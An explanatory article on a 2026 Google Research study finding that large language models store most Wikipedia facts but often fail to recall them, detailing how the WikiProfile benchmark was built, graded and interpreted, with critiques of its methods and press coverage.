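# Google's finding that language models store most facts but fail to recall many of them

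## What the study found and the ideas needed to follow it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, store many facts from their training text but still get simple factual questions wrong. The usual explanation is that the model never learned the fact. In 2026, researchers at Google Research and the Technion, a university in Israel, tested another explanation, that the model learned the fact but cannot produce it when asked.

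*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the band Oasis as its running example. Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A model given an encyclopedia text about the band's early days, cut off just before the club's name, may well supply "the Boardwalk". Without the text, the same model may name some other band when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. It may even fail on "Where did Oasis play their first show?" The paper measures how often models fail in this way, but it uses the gig only as an illustration and reports no model's score on it.

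In the strongest models it happens a lot. On 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 had stored 95–98%, in the sense that they could supply the missing name after reading the text that leads up to it. Yet the same models failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they had to answer straight away, which is somewhere between 560 and 730 facts. When they could reason first, they still failed on 11–12%. (The paper's introduction puts the larger range at 25–33%. Its results section has 26–34%, and so does Google's blog post.)

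Nitay Calderon, Eyal Ben-David, Zorik Gekhman, Eran Ofek and Gal Yona posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 15 February 2026 and presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). All five are at Google Research, and Calderon is also at the Technion. Calderon and Yona (2026) brought the work to a wider public in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a 12 August post on Google's research blog.

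Press coverage of the study contains two slips that can confuse readers. Darth Sahara (2026) writes in a subheading of *В Google выяснили, почему умные нейросети «тупят» на простых вопросах*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, that the models "know" 95–98% of the facts. Calderon and colleagues use "encode" for storage and reserve "know" for facts about which a model reliably answers four different questions. The subheading obscures the finding, because a model that knew 98% of the facts would have few left to fail on. Dickson (2026), in *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts*, an article for VentureBeat, gives the 26–34% as a share of the stored facts, but the paper's figure is a share of all the facts tested. This hardly changes the number, because nearly all the facts were stored.

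### How a model comes to hold a fact

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and keep adjusting the weights so that the token which really does come next gets a higher probability. For a text made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training pushes down the quantity

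$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model assigns. The formula has no term for truth. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, nobody labels the statements in the training text as true or false, and the model sees only examples of fluent language.

A model learns facts as a by-product of making the sum smaller. On a passage about Oasis, for example, it can do this by giving "Boardwalk" a high probability after "played their first gig at the". If it does so when the answer appears nowhere in its input, it has stored the fact in some form. Researchers call what a model holds in its weights *parametric knowledge*, as opposed to what it reads in a prompt or looks up. A *closed-book question* is one that the model must answer without a document or a search tool.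 *Memory in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, traces the idea of treating a language model as a store of facts to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), in which Petroni and colleagues tested how many facts they could get out of early models such as BERT without any further training.

Training on the passage raised the probability of "Boardwalk" after a particular run of words about Oasis, rather than adding an entry to a table of bands and their first gigs. It did not directly raise the probability of "Oasis" after a question about the Boardwalk, because the passage mentions the band first and the club second. To answer that question, the model has to carry over what it learned to a different arrangement of words. Calderon and colleagues argue that the learning often does not carry over far enough, and that recall gets harder as a question departs from the conditions in which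 the model learned the fact.

### Sampling, post-training and thinking

To write an answer, a model predicts one token, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text. The software that runs the model usually picks each token by a random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, the software draws it with probability proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$, where $T$ is the temperature. At $T=1$, the draws follow the model's own probabilities. When $T$ is near zero, the software almost always picks the top-scoring token.

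A language model can give different answers to the same question on different tries. When OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong. It also gave three wrong dates for his birthday. This variation makes a test based on single answers unreliable. If a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.6, such a test will mark it wrong four times in ten, so the result depends heavily on chance. Calderon and colleagues therefore drew eight answers to every question, at temperature 1, and judged the model on all eight.

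A model fresh from pretraining is not yet good at answering questions. It continues text, so it may follow a quiz question with another quiz question. *Post-training* is the further training that turns such a model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of requests with good replies, then on ratings of its own output. Calderon and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that this stage mostly teaches a model to make better use of what it learned in pretraining. They also cite work suggesting that new facts introduced at this stage can interfere with the model's use of older ones.

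In the study, *thinking* means text that a model generates before its answer, either by default or when prompted. Developers have trained some models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, to think by default. Others do so when the prompt tells them to reason step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting.

Thinking can help a model answer a question like the one about Oasis, even though there is nothing to work out, because the model predicts each token from the text before it, including what it has just written. If it first writes a few lines about the band's early years in Manchester, the text leading up to the answer becomes more like the passage in its training data where the club's name first appeared.

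With thinking on, a model might also infer a fact it never stored. For example, it might write that Oasis came from Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a well-known Manchester club in the 1990s and that new bands often played there, and correctly conclude that Oasis played their first gig at the club. Because a right answer could then come from memory or inference, Calderon and colleagues switched thinking off whenever they tested storage.

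### One wrong answer, two diagnoses

Suppose two models both wrongly answer "The Stone Roses" when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The first also fails to complete the encyclopedia passage about Oasis, so in the study's metaphor it has an empty shelf where the fact should be. The second completes the passage correctly every time, so it has the fact but has lost the key. In their lay summary for the conference listing of *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, the authors compare this second kind of failure to having a word stuck on the tip of the tongue. They also take the terms "encoding" and "recall" from research on human memory, though they do not claim that models remember the way people do.

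Ordinary accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, cannot distinguish the two cases. Both models score zero on the Boardwalk question. Asking more questions of the same kind does not help, because a model would score 70% whether the other 30% of the facts were missing from its weights or were stored there but could not be recalled.

Counting wrong answers separately from refusals to answer, as OpenAI recommends, shows how readily a model guesses but not whether its weights contain the answers it missed. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. The two models have similar accuracy, but o4-mini guesses far more readily. Finding out whether a model has stored a fact requires testing it in a second way, so Calderon and colleagues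 ask several questions about each fact and classify the fact, whereas earlier tests scored questions one at a time.

The diagnosis matters because the two failures call for different repairs. If a fact is missing, a developer can train a larger model, which has room for more facts, or add text that contains it. Some facts are likely to be missing. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified setting that a pretrained model's rate of false answers is at least roughly the fraction of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a capital city wrong, because capitals appear many times. This is consistent with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 having stored 95–98% of the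 facts tested, because those facts came from Wikipedia and, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge, are relatively prominent. The figure can't be assumed to hold for the birthdays of private people.

If the fact is already in the weights, the obvious places to intervene are in post-training and when the model answers, for instance by letting it think first. Calderon told Dickson that the standard reaction to factual errors is to scale up, with a larger model or more data: "Both are expensive, and if the facts are already encoded, neither helps." That claim is stronger than the paper's, whose discussion section lists adding model-generated question-and-answer pairs to the pretraining data among the ways the gap between storage and recall might be closed. More data of the right kind could well improve recall, but the paper's evidence is against assuming that size alone will.

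### The earlier view of errors on rare facts

Until recently, most researchers attributed language models' factual errors to missing knowledge, especially when the facts were obscure. Two papers posted in late 2022 and published at conferences in 2023 did much to establish this view.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each question in a trivia test. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about ten relevant documents to above 55% on questions with about ten thousand. They then trained a smaller model twice, once with the relevant documents for a sample of questions and once without. Accuracy dropped on the questions that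 had lost many documents, so the link between document count and accuracy looks causal. From the trend across model sizes, they estimated that good accuracy on rare facts might require a model with a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times larger than BLOOM.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They wrote 14,000 questions about people and things of varying fame, which they measured by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 20 billion parameters got 16% right. A version of GPT-3, which Kandpal and colleagues put at about 175 billion parameters, got 19%. Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models mostly memorize more of the popular facts. Like Kandpal's group, they recommended letting models look up rare facts.

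The measurements are not in dispute, but both groups inferred what a model had memorized from whether it could answer a closed-book question. Neither checked whether the model could complete a passage containing the fact. Even the retraining experiment doesn't show whether wrong answers came from a failure to store facts or a failure to recall them, since a fact that appears in thousands of documents, in varied wordings, might be easier to recall as well as more likely to be stored.

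Calderon and colleagues call their account "complementary" to the older one and write that the bottleneck has shifted. This is a more modest claim than saying that the earlier papers were mistaken. The older account may have been largely right for the models of 2022. The smallest model in the new study, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, had not stored 85% of the facts, and the largest Gemma 3, with 27 billion, had not stored 23%.

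## Choosing the facts and writing the questions

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark, WikiProfile, with ten tasks for each of the 2,150 facts. Every question had to have exactly one right answer. The facts come from running text instead of the databases of simple triplets (such as a film, the relation "directed by" and a name) that many earlier benchmarks use. WikiProfile can therefore include less regular facts, such as that hypothermia left a Canadian named Erika Nordby without a heartbeat for two hours.

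Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with thinking turned on, did nearly all the work of choosing the facts and writing the questions. It followed fifteen prompts that the researchers had refined by hand on about 100 documents and facts, which they then kept out of the benchmark.

### From 10,000 pages to 2,150 facts

The researchers took the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages and dropped any paragraph under 50 words. Gemini sorted the pages by topic and marked up to eight entities in each paragraph, such as people, places, dates and quantities, then picked up to three of them as candidate answers. The text before each candidate became its left context. The table shows the number of candidates at each later step. The researchers give only percentages for the middle steps, so the counts marked "about" are calculated from those.

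| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Pick possible answers | | 33,709 |
| Check that each is unique, stable and hard to guess | 21,678 | 12,031 |
| Sample evenly across topics and types of answer | 7,031 | 5,000 |
| Write direct questions, rejecting any too vague to fix | 45 | 4,955 |
| Search the web for rival answers | 10.6% | about 4,430 |
| Write and revise reverse questions | 2.2%, then 3.6% | about 4,180 |
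| Check each direct question against its reverse | 31.5% | about 2,860 |
| Search the web for rival answers to the reverse questions | 13.1% | about 2,490 |
| Add the other wordings and search again | 5.5% | 2,357 |
| Drop questions over 40 words and left contexts under 30 | about 157 | about 2,200 |
| Review by hand | 43 | 2,150 |

(Two of the counts don't quite fit. Three answers per paragraph should give at most 30,000 candidates, and 2,200 less 43 is 2,157. Neither discrepancy is large enough to matter for the results.)

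Applying the main rules for a usable fact reduced the set from 33,709 to 12,031. The left context had to allow only one answer. A sentence about Garfield's love of lasagna and something else fails because "pizza", "naps" and "Mondays" would all fit, while one about the city where the basketball coach Adrian Griffin grew up passes because any city but Wichita would be false.

The answer also had to be hard to guess. "South Africa" is too easy as the location of an airline in Johannesburg, because someone who has never heard of the airline could still supply it. "Iran" is too easy in a passage on the Strait of Hormuz that has just given the strait's Persian name. Vincent Price is acceptable as the actor who speaks on Michael Jackson's "Thriller". The rule leaves some room for judgment. The prompt classes "first modern Olympics" as an acceptable answer for the event that a stadium in Athens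 hosted, though it notes that the location is a hint.

Finally, the answer had to stay true over time. The median household income of the United States qualifies only if the text gives a year. The value of sales on redBus, an Indian bus-ticket site, qualifies because the text ties it to 2018.

Gemini judged uniqueness twice, once with the answer shown and once without, and then judged difficulty and stability in a separate pass. For each fact that passed, it wrote a direct question in words close to Wikipedia's, then revised it to make the expected answer clearer and to remove hints. For example, "Who produced" the film *Isi & Ossi* became "Which company produced" it, because the answer is Netflix. Gemini also removed the words "defending champion" from a question about which team played Detroit in the 1966 Stanley Cup finals, because a model could have used them to infer the answer from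 the previous year's result.

In the web check that came next, Gemini answered each question with the help of Google Search, and a further prompt filtered out the question if Gemini had asked for clarification or offered several possibilities. This catches ambiguous questions but can miss a wrong reference answer, because the prompt includes the answer from the search but not the one from Wikipedia, so this step doesn't compare the two.

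### Turning a fact around

Reverse questions, which ask for the subject of a fact, caused most of the later losses. For example, the film *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. Unlike the question of where it premiered, the reverse question "Which film premiered there?" has many answers. One of the study's prompts includes another film from the same festival, *Diabolik: Who Are You?* The researchers therefore added the director to the reverse question, which asks for the film directed by Paola Cortellesi that premiered at the festival.

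Only some details are allowed. For *Diabolik*, the directors' names are acceptable, but the comic strip behind the film isn't, because a model could then match the film to the comic without using the festival. Gemini had to reject a fact if no detail was acceptable. For example, Cumulus Media owns many radio stations, and adding a station's frequency would turn a question about ownership into one about frequencies.

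It is hard to choose details that identify the subject without giving it away. A model that knows Cortellesi directed *There's Still Tomorrow* can answer the reverse question without knowing where the film premiered. Details like this make reverse questions easier than they should be, so the study would understate how much harder they are than direct ones. Any ambiguity that the web check missed would lead the study to overstate the difference.

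Gemini next checked each pair of questions. It rejected a pair if the reverse question left out the direct question's answer, if either answer was easy to guess, or if either could change over time. A question whose answer was "National Flag of Canada Day" failed because it contained most of those words. This check removed nearly a third of the facts that reached it. Together, the steps for reverse questions removed about 44%, so WikiProfile over-represents facts that work in both directions.

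### One fact in ten tasks

One finished entry is about the band Love and Money, which three former members of the group Friends Again formed in Glasgow with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The band is the subject of the fact and Paterson is the object.

Two tasks test whether a model has stored the fact. In the *completion* task, the model has to continue the start of the Wikipedia page, which names the three musicians from Friends Again and breaks off just after "along with bassist". The *contextual* task gives nearly the same text but ends with a question asking for the bassist's name. The researchers added it because a chatbot may continue a passage sensibly without stating the fact being tested. For instance, a model could truthfully follow "Griffin grew up in" with "Kansas". The reverse question has no contextual version because the preceding text would often contain the answer, as in this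 example, where the passage opens with the band's name.

Four closed-book questions test whether the model knows the fact without that passage:

- The *direct* question asks for the bassist who formed Love and Money "along with three former members of Friends Again".
- The *direct natural* question asks the same thing more casually, with "the three guys from Friends Again".
- The *reverse* question asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again.
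- The *reverse natural* question is "Which band was formed by Bobby Paterson with three guys from Friends Again?"

The last four tasks test recognition by repeating these questions with four options each. The options are Bobby Paterson, James Grant, Neil Cunningham and Stuart Kerr for both direct questions, and Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue for both reverse questions.

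The reverse questions in this example are easier than they look. They mention Friends Again, so a model that knows what its members did next can answer "Love and Money" without having heard of Paterson. The multiple-choice versions also list Friends Again as an option, which a model can rule out from the question, so even one that knows nothing about either band has only three options to choose from. The options for the direct questions don't have this problem, although a model that knows Grant and Kerr came from Friends Again can eliminate both.

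One entry can't show how common these shortcuts are. They are worth counting, though, because the study draws conclusions from how well models answer reverse questions with and without options. Other researchers can count them, since WikiProfile and its 21,500 questions are now in Google Research's *Datasets*, a catalogue of the company's data releases.

### How the choices affect the results

The figure of 95–98% stored applies only to these 2,150 facts, not to all facts, everything in Wikipedia, or everything in the training data. Calderon and colleagues deliberately looked for facts that models had probably stored, so that even small models would have some to study. They took them from the opening paragraphs of pages on Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly train on. The length rules excluded very short entries, and the web check favoured facts that can be settled with a search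 engine. These choices should raise the storage figure, probably by more than the ban on guessable answers lowers it.

The selection of facts also affects the claim that recall is the main bottleneck. If a test contains few facts that a model hasn't stored, most of the model's errors have to be recall failures. On a test full of obscure facts, missing knowledge would account for a larger share of the errors. The selection does not make the recall failures any less real, however, because the model had stored the facts it failed to recall.

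Some facts may be too new for some of the models. The rules require answers that won't change, but they allow facts newer than a model's training data. One question asks which institution received the fossil "Apex" on loan in December 2024. If an older model's training data ended before then, it could not have stored the answer, but the miss would still count as a storage failure and lower that model's storage figure.

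The researchers reviewed a fact by hand only if Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 all failed at least one of its questions. That flagged 237 facts. They removed 43 as low quality and kept the other 194, which suggests that when all four models failed, the question was usually sound. But models would tend to answer a question correctly if it gave away the answer, so this review would tend to miss such questions. Removing only the faulty questions that models fail can raise their scores but not lower them. The effect is small, since the 43 facts are under 2% of the total.

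Any faulty questions that remain would have the opposite effect. In a further check of 50 facts that three of the four models had got wrong, the researchers found three errors. Such errors inflate recall failures in particular, because a model must pass all four closed-book questions to count as knowing a fact, but only one of the two storage tasks to count as having stored it. One bad question can therefore make a known fact look like a recall failure. The error rate in the check was 6%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Even if bad questions caused 17% of the recall failures without thinking, the rate of those failures would fall only from 26–34% to about 22–28%.

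Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, ran the web check and graded the answers, and it was also one of the thirteen models tested. This could favour Google's models, which may do better on questions worded by a related model. Gemini may also have been more likely to accept a fact as having one clear answer when it could already give that answer. The researchers did test the grading, and a grader based on GPT-5 agreed with theirs on 98% of a sample. They didn't test the other two possible biases by building a second set of questions with another company's model. Until someone does, small differences between Gemini and GPT models on WikiProfile deserve caution. The gap between what a single model has stored and what it can recall is more reliable, because Gemini wrote the questions used to measure both.

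### Building such a test for medicine or law

The researchers designed the pipeline so that others could run it on specialised texts, but several of its rules would work badly there. The right treatment often depends on the patient and on the current edition of a guideline, and legislatures amend statutes. A filter that keeps only questions with a single permanent answer would keep the names of syndromes and the dates of judgments but remove much of what doctors and lawyers need to know. Adding a date, a jurisdiction or a guideline edition to the question would make it possible to keep some of this material, as adding "2018" did for the redBus figure. Other questions would need a list of acceptable answers. Specialists would also have to decide which answers count as correct or partly correct. In one of the study's grading examples, "end-stage kidney disease" is partly right when the reference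 answer is "chronic kidney disease", but the difference between the two could matter a great deal in a clinic.

Reverse questions would be even harder. Many drugs cause nausea, so "Which drug causes nausea?" has no single answer. A medical version could keep reverse questions only where they are useful in practice, such as going from a set of symptoms to a disease, and report those results separately.

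The source text would need to be chosen with as much care, because the completion task depends on the model having trained on the passage or something close to it. That is a fair assumption for Wikipedia but not for a hospital's internal protocol or a paywalled law report. A model might fail to complete such a text and still have learned the fact elsewhere, so failure would be weak evidence that it hadn't stored the fact.

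To measure how much of the knowledge a profession needs is in a model's weights, researchers should take the facts from questions that practitioners ask, rather than search for facts the model probably holds. A model from outside the group under test should write the questions and grade the answers. Experts should then review a random sample, including questions that every model got right.

Running the finished test is fairly cheap. Calderon and colleagues estimate that a full profile of a leading model costs about $500. Eight answers to every task, both with and without thinking, make 344,000 answers at about 0.15 cents each. Thirteen models would give about 4.5 million answers, which matches the figure in their blog post. Leaving out the multiple-choice tasks would cut the number of answers by 40%, and drawing fewer answers per question would save more but make the results noisier. For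 a medical or legal version, the larger expense would probably be the experts' time.

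## Scoring the answers and classifying each fact

A full profile of one model produces too many answers to mark by hand, so Calderon and colleagues had another language model, the grader, mark them. They then used a few simple rules to put each fact into one of five classes. The rules are stricter for recall than for storage, which makes the gap between the two look wider than it would if both were held to the same standard.

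### Marking the answers

Each model answered every question eight times. In the runs without thinking, the researchers instructed it to give only the answer. In the runs with thinking, they instructed the models that reason only when prompted to put the answer at the end. For the multiple-choice tasks, they reshuffled the four options so that the right one appeared in each position twice and a model couldn't gain by favouring the first option.

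The grader was Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking on. It compared each answer with the reference answer from Wikipedia and gave it one of four marks:

- *Correct* answers contain the reference answer and don't contradict it. "17th Amendment" is enough for "Seventeenth Amendment to the United States Constitution", and a hesitant guess counts if it is right.
- *Incorrect* answers contradict the reference answer or the question, for example by putting nine people on a plane that carried ten. Adding "I think" makes no difference.
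- *Partially correct* answers are usually right but too general, such as "photographer" for a documentary photographer.
- *Other* covers answers that neither give the reference answer nor contradict it. "I don't know" belongs here, and so does "noted for his distinctive work" as a reply to a question about what kind of artisan someone was.

The researchers adapted the grader's prompt from SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). SimpleQA originally had only three marks. The researchers added the partial mark because it made the grader more consistent in early trials.

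Numerical answers are hard to grade. The prompt requires them to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. If a paper has 120,000 citations, "124k" is correct, "113k" is incorrect, and "around 100k" counts as "other". One model answered that "approximately 160 million" iPhone 11s had been sold. The reference answer was 159.2 million. Gemini marked the response correct, but a second grader, based on GPT-5, marked it incorrect. The researchers sided with Gemini, although 160 does not match 159.2 to the last significant figure.

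### The question grade

For a question $q$, let $c_q$ be the number of correct answers and $i_q$ the number of incorrect ones. The question's grade is

$$g(q)=\frac{c_q}{c_q+i_q}.$$

In the paper's example, three of a model's eight answers to a question are correct, one is incorrect, two are partially correct and two are marked "other". Only correct and incorrect answers are gradable, so the grade is $3/(3+1)=0.75$. A model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5, so this one passes. If all eight answers are gradable, the model needs five correct ones to pass, because four would give exactly 0.5.

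Dividing by all eight answers would have given the example 0.375, a fail. The study's formula doesn't penalize a model for declining to answer, so a model that was right once and wrote "I don't know" seven times would get a grade of 1, the same as a model that was right every time. Calderon and colleagues leave out the partial and other marks because any weight for them would be subjective.

This is the same formula as "correct given attempted", one of the measures Wei and colleagues used for SimpleQA. On some tests it changes the scores a great deal. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, gave models about 2,100 closed-book questions. GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% correctly and declined 67.6%, so leaving out the declined questions raises its score to 49.6%. GPT-5 declined only 13.3%, and its score rises from 55.7% to 64.3%. Cheng and colleagues point out that scoring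 only attempted questions rewards models for declining to answer, whereas ordinary accuracy rewards guessing.

The effect should be much smaller on WikiProfile, where fewer than 5% of answers were graded "partially correct" or "other". For GPT-5 mini, the researchers had to drop only the 1.5% of facts that had no gradable answers where they were needed. One likely reason for these low rates is that the facts are easier, since five open models had all failed every FACTS question. Another is the instruction to give only the answer, which discourages models from declining.

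Leaving out refusals makes sense for a diagnosis, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model has stored the fact. But a person who got no answer would still call it a failure, so anyone testing a model that often refuses would need to report the refusals separately.

### When a fact counts as encoded or known

For a fact $f$, let $E_f$ be the two context tasks that test storage (completion and contextual), and let $Q_f$ be the four closed-book questions. Then

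$$f \text{ is encoded if } g(q)>0.5 \text{ for at least one } q\in E_f,$$

$$f \text{ is known if } g(q)>0.5 \text{ for every } q\in Q_f.$$

The researchers tested storage only with thinking off, and knowledge both with and without it.

The researchers chose "at least one" for storage because a single success is enough evidence. A model is unlikely to name the right bassist most of the time, after a passage that doesn't mention him, unless its weights contain something about him. A single failure is much weaker evidence, since a chatbot may continue the passage in another sensible way. They chose "every" for knowledge because a model that knows a fact should be able to produce it however the question is worded and whichever of the two entities it asks for.

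Researchers had already debated how much a model must get right before it counts as knowing a fact. In early work, it only had to complete one sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is". *Defining Knowledge* (2024) discusses whether it should have to get all paraphrases right, and perhaps related facts too, such as whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami without knowing that he lives in Miami. The new study's standard is far from the strictest possible, because it requires two wordings and two directions but no related facts.

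The word "encoded" is more likely to mislead, because papers define it differently. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) uses consistent answers to reworded questions to tell whether a model has encoded a fact or only memorized sentences that state it. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model successfully reproduces it in context, and call their approach "encoding-via-memorization". A model that could only repeat a memorized sentence about Oasis would have encoded the fact by their definition but not by the 2024 paper's.

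### The five knowledge profiles

Three yes-or-no results determine a fact's profile for a given model.

| Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Encoding failure |
| Yes | No | No | Recall failure |
| Yes | Yes | Yes or no | Direct recall |
| Yes | No | Yes | Recall with thinking |
| No | No | Yes | Inference without encoding |

In the last profile, the model may have worked out the answer from other facts or made an educated guess. It may also have stored the fact in a way that the two context tasks missed. The table has no row for facts that a model knows without thinking but hasn't encoded, because the researchers left them out. These made up at most 0.5% of the facts for any model, and the researchers attributed them to chance or grading errors.

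A fact is still classified as direct recall even if the model gets it wrong with thinking on. The total for the three profiles in which a model knows the fact is therefore slightly higher than the model's actual performance with thinking, and the researchers describe this total as the model's potential.

The profile "recall failure" is also narrower than the recall failure in the study's headline. Calderon and colleagues define recall in their blog post as knowing a fact that is encoded, so a model can fail at it with or without thinking. The headline's 26–34% is the failure rate without thinking, and combines the profiles "recall failure" and "recall with thinking". For GPT-5, these are 12.2% and 21.5%, or 33.7% in total.

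To illustrate the rules, suppose a model with thinking turned off answers the questions about Bobby Paterson and the band Love and Money and receives the following invented grades.

| Task | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or other | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.40 |
| Contextual | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Direct | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Direct natural | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Reverse | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
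| Reverse natural | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.63 |

The model fails the completion task but passes the contextual one, so it has encoded the fact. It also passes all four closed-book questions, so the fact's profile is direct recall.

Suppose a second model gets the same results, except that it answers the reverse natural question correctly four times instead of five. Its grade on that question is 4/8, which is not above 0.5, so it doesn't know the fact without thinking. If the grade is the same with thinking, the profile is recall failure, even though 23 of the model's 32 closed-book answers without thinking were right. If the model answers that question correctly five times with thinking and its other three grades stay above 0.5, the profile is recall with thinking.

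Most facts will not be this close to the threshold. But a profile doesn't distinguish a fact the model narrowly missed on one question from one it never got right, and the two may need different fixes.

Two of the study's authors, Gekhman and Yona, had earlier worked on a finer-grained scheme. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) sorts facts into HighlyKnown, MaybeKnown, WeaklyKnown and Unknown, according to how reliably a model answers correctly when the worked examples in its prompt vary. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) uses a simpler version, based on whether a model answers a question correctly always, sometimes or never.

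Many facts fall into the middle grades. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), 46.6% of the facts were HighlyKnown and 32.4% were MaybeKnown. Ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, lowered accuracy on HighlyKnown facts by about 13 percentage points and did substantially more damage to MaybeKnown ones, a difference that a pass-or-fail label would hide.

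### How strict "known" is

The study's figures for GPT-5 show how much the all-four rule matters. GPT-5 had encoded 95.3% of the facts and recalled 61.6% directly, so it knew $61.6/95.3$, or about 65%, of what it had stored. On the same stored facts, it passed both direct questions for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74%. (Why reverse questions are harder is a separate matter.)

GPT-5 passed both questions in at least one direction for about $82.9+74-64.6=92.3\%$ of its stored facts. It passed only the direct pair for about 18%, only the reverse pair for about 9%, and neither pair for about 8%. Its failure rate on stored facts is therefore about 35% if it must pass in both directions, but about 8% if one direction is enough.

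Someone who asks GPT-5 a single question will meet fewer failures than the headline figure suggests. GPT-5 passes both wordings of the direct question for 82.9% of the stored facts, so it fails each wording for at most about 17%, roughly half the failure rate under the all-four rule. It passes both wordings of the reverse question for 74%, so it fails each of those for at most 26%. Passing means answering correctly more than half the time, so a person who asks only once may get a wrong answer to a question that GPT-5 passes, or a right answer to one that it fails.

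The researchers found no significant difference between the pass rates for the two wordings. Requiring a model to pass on both could still reduce the number of facts that pass, because the model may fail on different facts with each wording.

The storage tests ask only for the object of a fact, as the direct questions do, so comparing these two alone removes the difference in direction. GPT-5 still fails to answer the direct questions for about 17% of the facts that it could supply in context. The gap between storage and recall is real, but about half of it for GPT-5 comes from also requiring correct answers to the reverse questions.

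A good reason to keep the strict rule is that developers who want a model to use its knowledge in conversation, long documents and arguments can't choose which way round each question will be asked. For this purpose, the 34% is a useful measure of how often recall is unreliable, though it is a poor estimate of how often GPT-5 cannot produce a stored fact at all.

### Checking the threshold and the number of answers

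The researchers repeated the classification with five other thresholds, up to 0.99, where a model passes only if every gradable answer is correct. The leading models still encoded nearly all the facts, so lucky answers cannot explain the high storage figures. Recall failures caused a larger share of the errors as the threshold rose, as expected when a model has to pass four questions. At every threshold, models knew more than 10% of facts only with thinking, though this must refer to the stronger models, because none of the Gemma 3 models reaches 9% at 0.5.

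This check makes the criteria for both storage and recall stricter. The gap between them depends more on the rule of "at least one" for storage and "every" for recall, which the check does not change.

The check on the number of answers has a similar limit. The researchers had to sample answers partly because the companies behind most leading models don't reveal the probabilities that would make sampling unnecessary. To see whether eight answers were enough, they redrew the recorded answers at random 1,000 times and recalculated the share of facts that passed each of four tasks. With eight answers, 90% of the results for each task fell within a range less than one percentage point wide.

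This shows that the totals for single tasks are stable, but not that each fact is classified correctly. Suppose a model would answer each of the four closed-book questions correctly 80% of the time in the long run. With eight gradable answers per question, it would pass any one question with probability 0.94 and, if the draws are independent, all four with probability $0.94^4$, or about 0.79. The fact would therefore be wrongly classified as unknown about one time in five. At 90% accuracy on each question, that falls to one time in fifty.

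Chance has the opposite effect on storage, because a model has two tries and needs only one success. A model that was right 45% of the time on each context task would fail both in the long run, but would pass at least one in about 45% of tests. The result at 0.99 suggests few of the leading models' stored facts are doubtful for this reason. But some of their recall failures without thinking may be near misses that a larger sample would reclassify.

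### Checking the grader

A grader based on GPT-5 also marked 4,160 answers, drawn evenly from six tasks and all thirteen models. It agreed with Gemini on 98.2% of them. In most of the roughly 75 disagreements, Gemini marked the answer "partially correct" or "other" and GPT-5 gave a definite mark. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the choice of grader doesn't affect their results, because they leave those two marks out of the grade.

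That argument isn't quite sound. If Gemini marks an answer "other" and GPT-5 marks it "incorrect", using GPT-5 as the grader would count the answer and lower the grade. The researchers print fourteen of the disagreements, and in eight GPT-5 marked "incorrect" an answer that Gemini had treated more leniently. In one of these, a model had said that Heinrich Greinacher "discovered" a circuit when the question asked who "developed" it. A model may also give the same answer eight times, and the grader may misjudge it each time. With so few disagreements, however, the effect on the totals should be small.

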